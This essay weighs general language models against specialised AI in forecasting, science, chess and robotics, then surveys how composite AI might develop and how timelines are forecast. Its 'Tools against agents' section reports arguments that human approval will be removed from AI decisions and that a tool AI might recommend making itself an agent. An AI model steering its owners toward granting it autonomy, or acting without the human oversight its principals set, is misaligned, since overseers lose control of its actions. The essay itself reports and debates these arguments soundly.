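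Forecasting contests pit bots against people, because no narrow program could answer questions on subjects as different as elections and vaccines. Most of the competing bots are general language models with added software that searches the news and combines several estimates. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* compares the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters on the site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they led by about 20 points.

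### Proteins, weather and chess

Predicting a protein's shape is a very different job, because the input is a chain of amino acids and the output is a position in space for each atom. In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold 2 placed the protein's backbone with a median error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, while the next best method had an error of 2.8 ångströms. To get a structure, a chat model normally runs AlphaFold or a similar program.

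AlphaFold has become less specialised, however. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. It predicted how drugs attach to proteins more accurately than traditional programs built only for that task. It also drops some of the geometry built into AlphaFold 2 and instead learns to place atoms directly.

Weather forecasting has followed a similar course. For decades the best forecasts came from supercomputers that simulate the physics of the atmosphere. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast, a network trained on about 40 years of weather records, beat the leading European simulation on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures, and it produced a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on one chip. Microsoft's Aurora (2025) was trained on weather and climate data, and its developers then adapted it to air pollution, ocean waves and tropical cyclones. These networks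 are much broader than the programs they compete with, but none of them can work with language. They also start each forecast from an estimate of the current weather that conventional physics software helps to produce.

Chess is the clearest case of a specialised program staying ahead of general models. In August 2025 the website Kaggle held a chess tournament for general language models. OpenAI's o3 won the final 4–0, and Magnus Carlsen, who was commentating, estimated its rating at about 1,200, the level of a casual club player. Another model forfeited a match because it kept attempting illegal moves. Stockfish, a free chess program, is rated around 3,600 on computer lists, which use a somewhat different scale. The models of late 2026 are far more capable than o3, so the gap may have narrowed. But Stockfish examines millions of positions a second, and a language model can't do anything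 like that by itself.

The tasks on which general models have caught up consist largely of reading and writing, and what the models learn from other text is useful for them. Protein coordinates and grids of air pressure have little to do with the rest of a general model's training, and specialised models can be trained on large collections of exactly the right data.

### Robot control

Controlling a robot combines both kinds of job. A robot told to arrange digit blocks into the largest possible number has to work out the answer, which training on text prepares a model to do, and then grip and place each block, which text hardly covers. Engineers have usually used separate systems for these two parts. A general model plans, and a network trained on recordings of robots, called a policy, turns camera images into movements.

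*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-6 Astra could control robots without a specialised robot policy. At each step, the model received three camera views and the position of two simulated robot arms, and replied with the positions the grippers should move to. Ordinary geometry software converted these into joint movements. Over 42 tasks with 50 attempts each, Astra had a higher average success rate than all 40 robot policies on the public leaderboard, the best of which was DM0.5.

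| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | Best of the nine leading robot policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% | 17.0% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 20.4% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% | 32.3% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 47.4% |
| Open-ended | 31.0% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| **Average** | **22.5%** | **19.3%** | **24.3%** |

Astra beats every individual policy on average, but choosing the best policy for each type of task would beat Astra. This comparison slightly favours the policies, because the best ones are chosen after the results are known. Using Astra for generalisation and open-ended tasks and the best policies for the rest would raise the average to 32.3 per cent. The differences are even larger on individual tasks. Astra solved equations with blocks in 40 per cent of attempts, which no policy ever did. It never inserted tubes into a rack, which DM0.5 did 59 per cent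 of the time, and it knocked over towers while reaching for the next block.

Zhang and colleagues also helped Astra by giving it a written description of each task and its scoring stages, which the policies had not received. The older GPT-5.5 had the same description but succeeded in under 1 per cent of attempts.

Other tests show the same weakness in exact movement. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) designed tasks that are easy to understand but need precise combinations of turning and sliding. Astra completed 11.1 per cent of them. The evidence on memory conflicts. DM0.5 was ahead in the table above, but in *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) Astra succeeded in 737 of 800 attempts, or 92.1 per cent. The best specialised entry succeeded in 60.8 per cent, or 75.5 per cent with nine times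 more training data. A system in which Astra only planned and other software moved the arm had reached 79.1 per cent. So adding specialised parts doesn't automatically help, though these systems also differed in other ways.

On 16 tasks with real two-armed robots, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2 per cent of the time, more than double the 19.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra also tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

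A humanoid robot is harder to control because it has to walk and use two hands. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test using a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. Each model had five practice runs at each of ten tasks, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then faced ten new scenes per task. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part on a conveyor. But across all the models tested, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine.

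Google DeepMind still builds models specifically for robots. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduces the company's most capable one, which turns images and instructions into actions. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the right order with 96 per cent success, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). A separate model kept track of the whole job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The 96 per cent can't be compared with Astra's 61 per cent, because it comes from a single repeated job in a real factory, with an undisclosed number of trials, while Astra's comes from ten varied jobs in simulation. The Google system is not a pure specialist, because the Gemini Robotics line began in 2025 as a version of the general Gemini model with further training on robot actions.

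Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many robot benchmarks into one index, in which general language models now hold the top two places. Playground suspects that AI companies have begun training these models for robots. Models that are better at coding are usually better at controlling robots too, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 382 points higher than its coding skill predicted, enough to multiply its odds of outscoring a rival by about nine. If Playground is right, some of the improvement came from training for robots rather than from general ability.

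*OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reports that the company moved its robot researchers onto other teams after finding that its general models could control robots directly. OpenAI was also under pressure to cut costs, so the reorganisation is only weak evidence about whether general or specialised models work better for robots.

### When training on many jobs helps

A general model gains from its breadth if transfer outweighs negative transfer, and researchers have measured both. In 2023 the Open X-Embodiment Collaboration pooled recordings from 22 kinds of robot. In laboratories with little data, a network trained on the pooled recordings succeeded about 50 per cent more often than the methods those laboratories had developed for their own robots. In laboratories with a lot of data, the same network did no better than one trained on the local robot alone. A much larger network,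 trained on the same recordings but starting from a general vision and language model, did better than both.

Languages show a similar pattern. In 2020 Alexis Conneau and colleagues at Facebook trained networks of a fixed size on more and more languages. Languages with little text of their own benefited at first from related ones. But as the number of languages rose from 7 to 100, average accuracy on a test of understanding fell from 71.8 to 67.7 per cent. A larger network made up the loss at 30 languages but not at 100. So negative transfer is partly due to limited network size, and is less severe in large general models than in small ones.

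People often confuse this with Sutton's bitter lesson, that more computation tends to beat built-in human knowledge. Sutton's 2019 essay was about two methods, search and learning. His first example is chess. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 mainly by searching an enormous number of positions, which disappointed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game.

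Sutton's lesson is about general methods, but a general method can produce a very specialised system. AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, knowing only the rules. In 100 chess games against the Stockfish of that time, it won 28 and drew 72. DeepMind used the same method for all three games but trained a separate network for each. Stockfish's developers added a small neural network in 2020, and the program still plays only chess. GraphCast's learned weather forecasts beat those based on hand-written physics, but the system is no good at other jobs.

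The bitter lesson favours general models only if jobs overlap enough for shared training to help, or if developers spend much more on general models than anyone spends on a specialist. Both seem to be true of mathematics. The difference in spending makes the whole record hard to interpret, because the argument from limited resources that Goldfeder and colleagues make assumes equal budgets, and none of these contests held budgets equal. If a general model cost far more to train than AlphaProof and then overtook it, that shows specialists don't always win, but it doesn't refute the argument from limited resources.

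### Do general models win by specialising inside?

Goldfeder and colleagues also reply that successful general models are really collections of specialists. They cite mixture-of-experts models, which have routers and experts like those of the brain-inspired language model in section five. For each piece of text, the router scores every expert in a layer and uses only those that score highest.

Suppose a layer has four experts, A to D, and the router gives them scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. If the model uses the top two, a standard formula gives A a weight of e² / (e² + e¹) = 0.73 and B a weight of 0.27. The layer's output is 0.73 times A's result plus 0.27 times B's, and the model doesn't run C or D. In Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral released in 2023, each layer has eight experts and uses two at a time, so the model uses only about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters for each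 piece of text.

Mistral's researchers compared which experts handled biology papers, philosophy papers and other kinds of text, and saw no obvious pattern by topic. The choice of expert depended more on surface features, such as the indentation in computer code. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found clearer specialisation in OLMoE (2024), a model with many smaller experts. Some of these handled a much larger share of scientific papers or code than of ordinary text. How far experts divide the work by subject evidently depends on the model's design.

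Developers also use routing simply because it saves computation. In 2021 William Fedus, Barret Zoph and Noam Shazeer reported that their Switch Transformer, which sends each piece of text to one expert per layer, reached the same quality as an ordinary network up to seven times faster on the same hardware. This speed-up doesn't show that the experts correspond to jobs people would recognise.

The small specialised cores described in section four are the better evidence for the reply, but many tasks also share neurons, so the reply is probably half right. Anyone who makes it, though, concedes most of what was in dispute about products. If one trained network can hold the specialised parts for both geometry and forecasting, and the shared neurons help with both, a developer doesn't need to build two systems. The reply would also be impossible to refute if any division inside a network counted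 as specialisation, because almost every large network has some.

### Doing the job, calling a tool or writing one

A report that a general model "can play chess" could mean that it chose the moves itself, that it sent the position to Stockfish and copied the answer, or that it wrote a new chess program and ran it. All three may look the same to the user. The specialised program is no longer needed in the first case but is still needed in the second. In the third, the general model has made a new specialised tool.

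*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested all three with robots in the months before GPT-6 Astra. The language models completed between 0 and 5.5 per cent of tasks when they commanded a robot arm directly in a simulated kitchen. They did far better when they supervised an existing robot policy and could accept, change or replace each movement it proposed, but they all still did worse than the policy alone on the tasks it had been trained for. Claude Mythos Preview, the best at direct control, overrode the policy too often, whereas GPT-4o had relied too much on the specialised program for faces. The strongest models sometimes succeeded when supervising the policy on three new tasks that it could never complete by itself.

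Several models also wrote short control programs that balanced a four-legged robot for nearly two seconds, although most of them could not balance it by choosing each motor command themselves. Given four hours and a graphics processor, some trained walking policies from scratch. On simple control problems, nearly all the models did better by writing a program directly than by training a network.

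The best models have since begun to write their own tools as part of their work. ARC Prize singled out the custom tools GPT-6 Astra built while it played unfamiliar games. In the humanoid test, a model carried over its own notes and code from practice, so its 61 successes came partly from software it had written for those ten tasks. A general model that writes its own tools doesn't need a ready-made specialised system, but it still relies on specialised programs.

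### Cost and speed

A specialised model can remain in use without being more accurate than a general one. *nanoG1* is a small network that makes a simulated humanoid with 29 joints walk in any direction it is told to. It trains in 58.9 seconds on a single graphics processor, down from 6.1 hours before six days of work to speed it up. It can't do anything else, but it runs in a web browser.

General models are slow and expensive by comparison. According to Playground, the best one fully completed about one in ten of the hardest tasks on a set of real robots, and each success took about 30 minutes and cost about $115. Berman and colleagues estimated that keeping a legged robot upright requires about 83 commands a second, while the language models they tested could produce one every few seconds. That is too slow for them to control balance directly for now.

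Dividing the work reduces the number of tokens (pieces of text or image) the general model uses, as well as the errors. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), Astra used about 22.6 million tokens per attempt when it controlled the arms itself, and 12.5 million when it shared control with a robot policy.

The choice then depends on how often the job recurs. Suppose a company could train a robot policy for one job for $100,000 and run it for $1 a time. If a general model costs $115 a time and needs no extra training, the policy becomes cheaper after about 880 repetitions. Playground projects that the general model's cost could fall to about $12 within a year if the recent pace continues, which would raise the break-even point to about 9,100 repetitions. A factory that sorts brackets all day would reach that in weeks, so the policy would still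 be worth training there, but not for a household that wants a different odd job done every afternoon.

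## How would general AI develop if it were built from specialised parts?

A general model that calls a calculator, or writes a control program for a robot, already gets some of its ability from specialised parts. Some researchers expect such combinations to grow until they can do everything a person can, without anyone building a single system with all those abilities. If they are right, general AI may have no clear date of arrival.

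### Comprehensive AI Services

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) gives the most detailed account of how general AI could develop from specialised parts. His model, Comprehensive AI Services, starts from what companies use AI for, which is mostly to provide services such as translation and speech recognition. Each service does a bounded task, meaning that it delivers a particular result with limited resources in a limited time. A translation program may need to draw on knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology to translate well, but it uses that knowledge only to translate, and its task ends when the text is translated.

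Developing a new service also consists of tasks, such as finding out what the client wants, proposing a design, testing the result and upgrading it later. If AI can eventually speed up every task that people do, it can speed up these too. Drexler therefore expects developers to automate AI development piece by piece. Other services, rather than the translation program itself, would produce a better version of it, and people could test that version before release.

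Drexler uses self-driving cars to show how far AI development can differ from human learning. A developer can collect the experience of a whole fleet, perhaps millions of miles a day, train one new version and install it in every car, so no single car has to learn anything. Drexler thinks it is a mistake to treat the ability to learn and the ability to do a job as one thing in AI, though we tend to do so because a person learns and works with the same brain.

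To explain how bounded services could add up to general intelligence, he pictures all possible tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together. Each service is a tile that covers some of the space, and broader services are larger tiles. A gap is a kind of task for which nobody has built a service. When a request falls into a gap, a development service builds a new tile. The first such request is therefore slow and takes many resources to handle, but later ones take few. If existing methods can't fill the gap, the request goes to still slower services that do AI research. No single service would be generally intelligent, but the whole collection would be, because it could extend itself to any task.

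The collection also needs a way to find the right service for each request. Drexler suggests comparing vectors, as face matchers do. Suppose the first number in a vector measures how much a task involves language and the second how much it involves pictures. A request to describe a photograph might be (0.6, 0.8), a translation service (1, 0), a captioning service (0.71, 0.71) and a face matcher (0, 1). Multiplying each of the request's numbers by the service's matching number and adding the results gives 0.6 for the translation service, 0.99 for the captioning service and 0.8 for the face matcher, so the request goes to the captioning service. If every score were low, that would suggest the collection lacks a suitable service.

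Agents are one product among many in this model. People will want some, but Drexler sees little reason to build a single agent with every ability, since the services could do whatever it did. He also thinks most knowledge falls into loosely connected blocks. Learning organic chemistry hardly helps with financial management, so people learn the two separately, and the manager of a chemical company needs only a little of each. He argues that putting both jobs into one system would reproduce the division inside it and make it harder to see. Researchers have found specialised cores inside language models, which fits this argument, but they have also found that different tasks share many neurons, which does not fit it.

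Drexler revisited his report in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. He had expected a separate system for each service, but one language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He still thought his account was broadly right, because developers use instructions or further training to turn a general model into a particular service. In 2019 he had argued that an all-purpose agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services. He now thought that language models had weakened that argument significantly, though not decisively, and that somebody would probably build such agents.

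If one model can do the jobs of most of the specialised systems in a collection, most of the collection's generality comes from that model. Drexler's expectation that broad ability would come from combining narrow systems has mostly failed for work with text, though it has held up better for chess and protein structures.

### A manager with expert staff

Also in 2023, the blogger titotal made a simpler case for a similar design. A manager model would divide each job into parts and assign them to expert systems, much as a company assigns work to its staff. titotal's example was a video essay for YouTube. A developer could train a single network on a vast number of finished videos, but titotal expected this to produce nonsense. The developer could instead have a chatbot write the script, a speech program read it aloud and an image generator illustrate it. Each expert system could learn from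 far more data than the single network, because there are many more texts, recordings and pictures than video essays.

Titotal argued that specialised systems would still be more efficient, even if a general model eventually learned to do their tasks and they couldn't learn to do everything it does. Stockfish can't make an illegal chess move because its programmers built in the rules, while ChatGPT often made illegal moves at the time. A general model that needed to win a chess game might therefore run Stockfish. Similarly, people can learn to do enormous sums in their heads, but few do because they have calculators.

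The prediction about video held for about two years, until Google released Veo 3 in May 2025. Veo 3 is a single model that generates short clips with matching speech and sound. A full video essay is much longer, and a separate language model can still usefully write the script. Titotal had said that experts would likely have an advantage in the near term, that this was less certain later, and that skill in one field might transfer to another.

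Titotal also suggested that the manager doesn't have to be the most capable part, just as the head of an engineering team doesn't have to be the best engineer. That is true only if the manager can tell when an expert is wrong, and GPT-4o often failed to tell when a face matcher was wrong.

Tomašev and colleagues base their patchwork hypothesis partly on cost. The best general model is too expensive for most jobs, so companies use cheaper ones that are good enough. Suppose the best model costs $1 per task and a small specialised model costs 2 cents but can handle only 80 per cent of tasks. A router that sends each task to the cheapest adequate model lowers the average cost to about 22 cents. The expensive model still accounts for 20 of those cents and does every task the small one can't. These savings are therefore a good reason to expect composite systems, but not to expect specialists to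 do their hardest work.

Tomašev and colleagues think standards for connecting AI agents to tools and to each other may contribute as much to general ability as improvements in individual agents do. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol in 2024 as a standard way to connect models to tools and data, and Google followed in 2025 with Agent2Agent, a standard for communication between agents. A shared standard can reduce the software needed to connect 10 models to 100 tools from as many as 1,000 pieces, one for each pair, to 110, one for each model and each tool.

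Adoption may still be slow. When factories switched to electricity, owners first had to spend money reorganising the work, and measured productivity suffered before it rose. Tomašev and colleagues expect something similar with AI agents, unless standards make agents so easy to connect that companies adopt them very quickly.

Unlike Drexler, Tomašev and colleagues are mainly concerned with a general intelligence that nobody plans. Agents with different owners could hire one another, buy skills or borrow tools until the network could do things that no single agent could. This might happen gradually, as skills accumulate, or suddenly, if somebody introduces a much better program for assigning tasks to agents. Either way, there might be no clear moment when AGI arrived, and people might not notice until later. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for stable groups of agents that exchange a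 lot of information, and tracking how fast the abilities of the best groups grow.

### Would the parts work together?

All three accounts assume that someone can build the parts separately and join them later. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, gives a reason to doubt this. He describes intelligence as a system of interdependent subsystems, many of which serve the other subsystems rather than any task in the outside world. He compares them to the heart, which is specialised for supplying the rest of the body with oxygen rather than for a task such as chasing prey. Without a heart, a person dies rather than becoming slightly less capable.

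Yudkowsky argues that evolution could build complicated organs only by adding to parts that were already useful and widespread. If a working eye required five independent genes, each found in 20 per cent of a population, only one individual in 3,125 would have all five, and having four would be no use. He concludes that our ancestors had highly developed subsystems long before they had general intelligence. Because engineers can plan ahead, he expected a successful AI project to take the opposite course, beginning with a full set of primitive subsystems that formed a "complete but imbecilic mind" and then improving them all.

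Some subfunctions aren't essential for short tasks. Patients can lose arithmetic or the ability to form new memories and still hold a conversation. Such losses matter more in long projects. An agent that can't remember last week's decisions may write an excellent paragraph but still ruin a year-long project.

Parts that work well alone can still fail in combination. If a project passes between agents 20 times and each handover succeeds 98 per cent of the time, the project succeeds only 67 per cent of the time, unless somebody notices and corrects the errors. At 99.9 per cent per handover, it succeeds 98 per cent of the time. A modest improvement in how agents work together can make a composite system much more useful, even if no agent gets better at its own job.

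A third possibility is that one network acquires the specialised parts in training, so nobody has to join them. Cannell thought the brain acquires its parts this way, and large language models have since developed some internal divisions that no engineer planned. Their history also partly fits Yudkowsky's prediction, since early models did many jobs badly and later ones did most of them better. But he warned against expecting one simple principle to produce all the abilities of intelligence. Predicting the next word is a very simple principle, and it has produced far more of those abilities than his argument would suggest.

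### Tools against agents

Another objection is that agents will displace tools. In this dispute, "tool" has a different meaning. It refers to any system, specialised or general, that gives answers and leaves any action to people. Holden Karnofsky, who proposed building advanced AI in this form, compared it to Google Maps, which works out and displays the best route, while the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would work out the route and also drive the car.

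In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that tools will lose this competition for two reasons, the first of which is economic. If half the time a trade takes is spent waiting for a person to approve it, improving the trading program can at most double the speed of trading, so competitors will remove the person. Branwen's example is chess played by teams of people and computers. People at first chose most of the moves, then picked from the computer's suggestions, and from about 2007 affected the result mostly by making mistakes.

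His other reason is that acting improves thinking. A medical trial that can stop as soon as the result is clear often needs only a fraction of the patients of a fixed-size trial. Similarly, an AI that chooses which data to collect, which experiment to run or how long to work on a question can learn more from the same resources. Branwen adds that an agent can always choose only to answer, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. He acknowledges that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

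*Tools want to become agents*, a short forum post, suggests that a tool could recommend being made into an agent. If asked for the best plan to reach a goal, it would consider all its owner's resources, including the tool, and the best plan might be to let it pursue the goal itself. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the companion site to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, developers also build agents because their users want them.

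The computer scientist Boaz Barak replied to Branwen that agents and tools will specialise more than they compete. He thinks the most efficient way to turn computation into intelligence is to train a very large model to predict a fixed body of data, so such models will supply most of the intelligence even inside agents. Barak and Branwen have both been partly right. Developers still begin by training a network to predict data, then train it further by rewarding success at tasks, and sell the result as an agent.

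This leaves open whether general AI will consist of specialised parts, because an agent can be narrow, as a trading program is, and a model that only answers questions may cover every subject. Branwen's argument gives a reason to expect a system made of such parts to assign its own work without waiting for a person. Drexler could accept that, since the AI services he describes include agents.

### Teams of agents in practice

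The agent teams that developers have described in detail have the structure that titotal expected, but they are made of general models instead of specialists. In June 2025 Anthropic described a research system in which one model, Claude Opus 4, plans a search and gives parts of it to several copies of a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4. On the company's own test, the system did 90 per cent better than Claude Opus 4 working alone. It used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents typically used about four times as many. So part of the advantage came from using more computation, and none of it required a model that specialised in a particular field.

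Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, went further in February 2026 by having 16 copies of one model write a compiler, a program that turns code in the language C into instructions a computer can run. The copies had no manager. Each chose its next task, and a few had particular duties, such as removing duplicated code. For about $20,000, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that could compile the Linux operating system.

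Integration was the difficult stage. While the compiler was failing hundreds of small tests, each copy could work on a different one. But Linux is one large program, so all the copies ran into the same error and overwrote one another's corrections. Carlini solved this coordination problem himself, with the help of a specialised program. He had GCC, an existing compiler, handle most of the files, which let each copy look for errors in a different part.

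Drexler and titotal were right about the division of labour and the continuing use of specialised software, but they did not expect the members of a team to be the same model with different instructions. One of the robot tests also showed that replacing a member with a more specialised program doesn't always help. A single company designed each of these teams, whereas the network that concerns Tomašev and colleagues would be unplanned.

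### The slowest part

If the necessary parts are developed at different times, how much AI speeds up a job depends mostly on what it can't yet do. Suppose a job takes a person 100 hours, and AI learns to do 90 hours' worth of it 100 times faster. That portion now takes 0.9 hours and the rest still takes 10, so the whole job takes 10.9 hours, which is about 9 times faster. Even if the AI did its portion instantly, the job would be only 10 times faster.

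Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If *p* is the fraction of the work that speeds up and *s* is how many times faster it becomes, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

| Share of the job that AI does 100 times faster | Hours left out of 100 | Speed-up of the whole job |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.5 | 2 times |
| 90% | 10.9 | 9 times |
| 99% | 1.99 | 50 times |
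| 100% | 1 | 100 times |

In the last rows, automating the first 90 per cent of the job makes it 9 times faster, and automating the remaining 10 per cent makes it another 11 times faster. Output can therefore jump late and suddenly even when parts arrive at a steady rate, which people who expect gradual change often overlook.

The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another and that nobody changes the job. In practice, people rearrange their work to make more use of what has become cheap. If writing code costs almost nothing, a company may build five versions of a program and let customers choose, instead of spending weeks in meetings to choose one in advance. The slowest step then delays the work less than the formula implies.

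Suppose general AI needs ten abilities, and each has a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2030. If they arrive independently, the chance of having all ten by then is one in 1,024, and each would need a 93 per cent chance to make the overall chance even. If they always arrive together, the overall chance is 50 per cent. Two forecasters could therefore agree about every ability but differ by a factor of about 500 on the chance of general AI by 2030, because they disagree about how closely the abilities are connected.

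AI test results suggest an answer between the two. Scores on most tests rise together across models, but memory storage did not improve along with other abilities between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Computing power may not be the main limit on how fast general AI develops. Drexler considered a program from 2014 that could classify 10 images a second using about 10 billion operations a second, a hundred-thousandth of the capacity of a machine that cost $150,000 in 2017. If the same work would occupy 1 per cent of a person's visual cortex, or roughly a thousandth of the brain, the machine has about 100 times the brain's capacity. The 1 per cent is a guess, and if the true figure were 0.01 per cent, the machine and the brain would have equal capacity. Drexler got similar results for speech recognition, so he thought affordable computers could probably match the brain given the right software.

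### Abilities that arrive together

A general learner would gain many abilities at once, because each improvement to its training or design would affect most of what it does. People would notice progress mainly when developers released new models, with gains in law, chemistry and programming in the same month. Forecasters could predict its abilities from a few trends, but they would need a separate forecast for each part of a system built from specialised parts.

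A missing shared component could have the same effect in a composite system. For example, AI might be able to do every task that takes less than a day in 20 occupations, but be unable to replace an employee in any of them because it doesn't retain what it learned the week before. The number of fully automated occupations could stay at zero for years, then rise to 20 when somebody solved the memory problem. Anyone who counted only automated occupations would see no progress and then a sudden jump, even though most of the parts had been ready for a long time. A better program for assigning work to agents, of the kind Tomašev and colleagues describe, could have a similar effect.

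AI research is a special case, because automating it could speed up the arrival of every other part. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) base their forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on this idea. They ask when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In November 2026 they all expected this to happen in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development much. They cited an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. They calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, five months earlier than in a scenario they had already published.

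By Amdahl's law, if AI does some research tasks 100 times faster and leaves the others unchanged, a speed-up of 1.7 times means it has taken over tasks that used to fill about 42 per cent of the time. AI would have to speed up the remaining tasks too, which may include choosing good questions and waiting for experiments to run, before research became 10 or 100 times faster. But the table above shows how quickly that could happen once the last tasks are automated.

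### Current forecasts

Much of the disagreement between published forecasts comes from how many parts each one requires. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a spring 2026 survey that used a very demanding definition of AGI, under which an AI had to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The date therefore depends on the occupation where AI takes longest to reach that level.

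The panel put the chance of AGI arriving before 2100 at 80 per cent. If it does, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (a person with an unusually good record of predicting world events) in 2047. The middle half of the experts' estimates ran from 2039 to 2065. Because these dates assume that AGI arrives by 2100, the panel's overall chance of AGI by 2050 is closer to 40 per cent than to 50.

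AI could become superhuman at AI research in 2027 and not at every office job until 2050, if progress in the other jobs is very slow. But Lifland and colleagues see the matter as urgent because they think a superhuman AI researcher would bring superhuman AI to those jobs much sooner.

Recent experience favours forecasts with earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, and AI experts had underestimated it too. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months took between six and 18. This is a good but not conclusive reason to distrust the panel's later dates, because people can underestimate how fast the quickest abilities improve and still be right about the slowest.

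Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between tasks where a computer can check success and open-ended tasks where it can't. A proof either passes the checker or fails, so software can train a model on millions of attempts without human judgement. A research paper needs a worthwhile question and evidence that fits it, and people may argue about both for years. When Kapoor and colleagues had leading agents write papers on AI, expert reviewers firmly rejected them.

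This result bears on the forecast for 2027. Much of AI research is work that a computer can score, such as making a program faster or a model's predictions more accurate. If progress depends mostly on that work, Lifland and colleagues may be right even if agents remain bad at writing papers. But if it depends mainly on new ideas that nobody can score in advance, open-ended research could be the slowest part for a long time. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their test with newer models.

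They also think the slowest part often lies outside AI. Suppose a new drug takes four years to discover and eight years to test and approve. Making discovery 100 times faster shortens the total from 12 years to just over eight, so drugs arrive about one and a half times as fast. To speed this up much more, people would have to change how they test drugs. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet rather than with a new species. On this view, AI could have the abilities needed for most work decades before it does most of that work.

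### What to watch

We can't tell which path AI is taking from one impressive result alone, because a composite system and a general learner may pass the same test.

| Observation | Favours separate parts | Favours one general learner |
|---|---|---|
| Testers remove a system's tools and other agents | It loses most of its abilities | It keeps most of them |
| A developer replaces a team's experts with copies of one model | The team gets much worse | The team does about as well |
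| Users bring a new kind of problem | The system fails until somebody adds a program for it | The system improves with instructions or practice |
| A developer trains a model further in one field | Only that field improves | Unrelated fields improve too |
| New abilities appear | On separate dates, each after work on that ability | Together, when a new model comes out |

If AI instead lacks a component that many fields need, adding it should greatly improve performance on long jobs in those fields and make little difference to short ones. A developer could test this for memory by giving one model, with its parameters fixed, a month of work in law, accounting and programming, once with a new memory system and once without. If success rises in all three fields while scores on one-hour tasks stay the same, poor memory was limiting performance in all three. If only programming improves, each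 field probably has its own obstacle.
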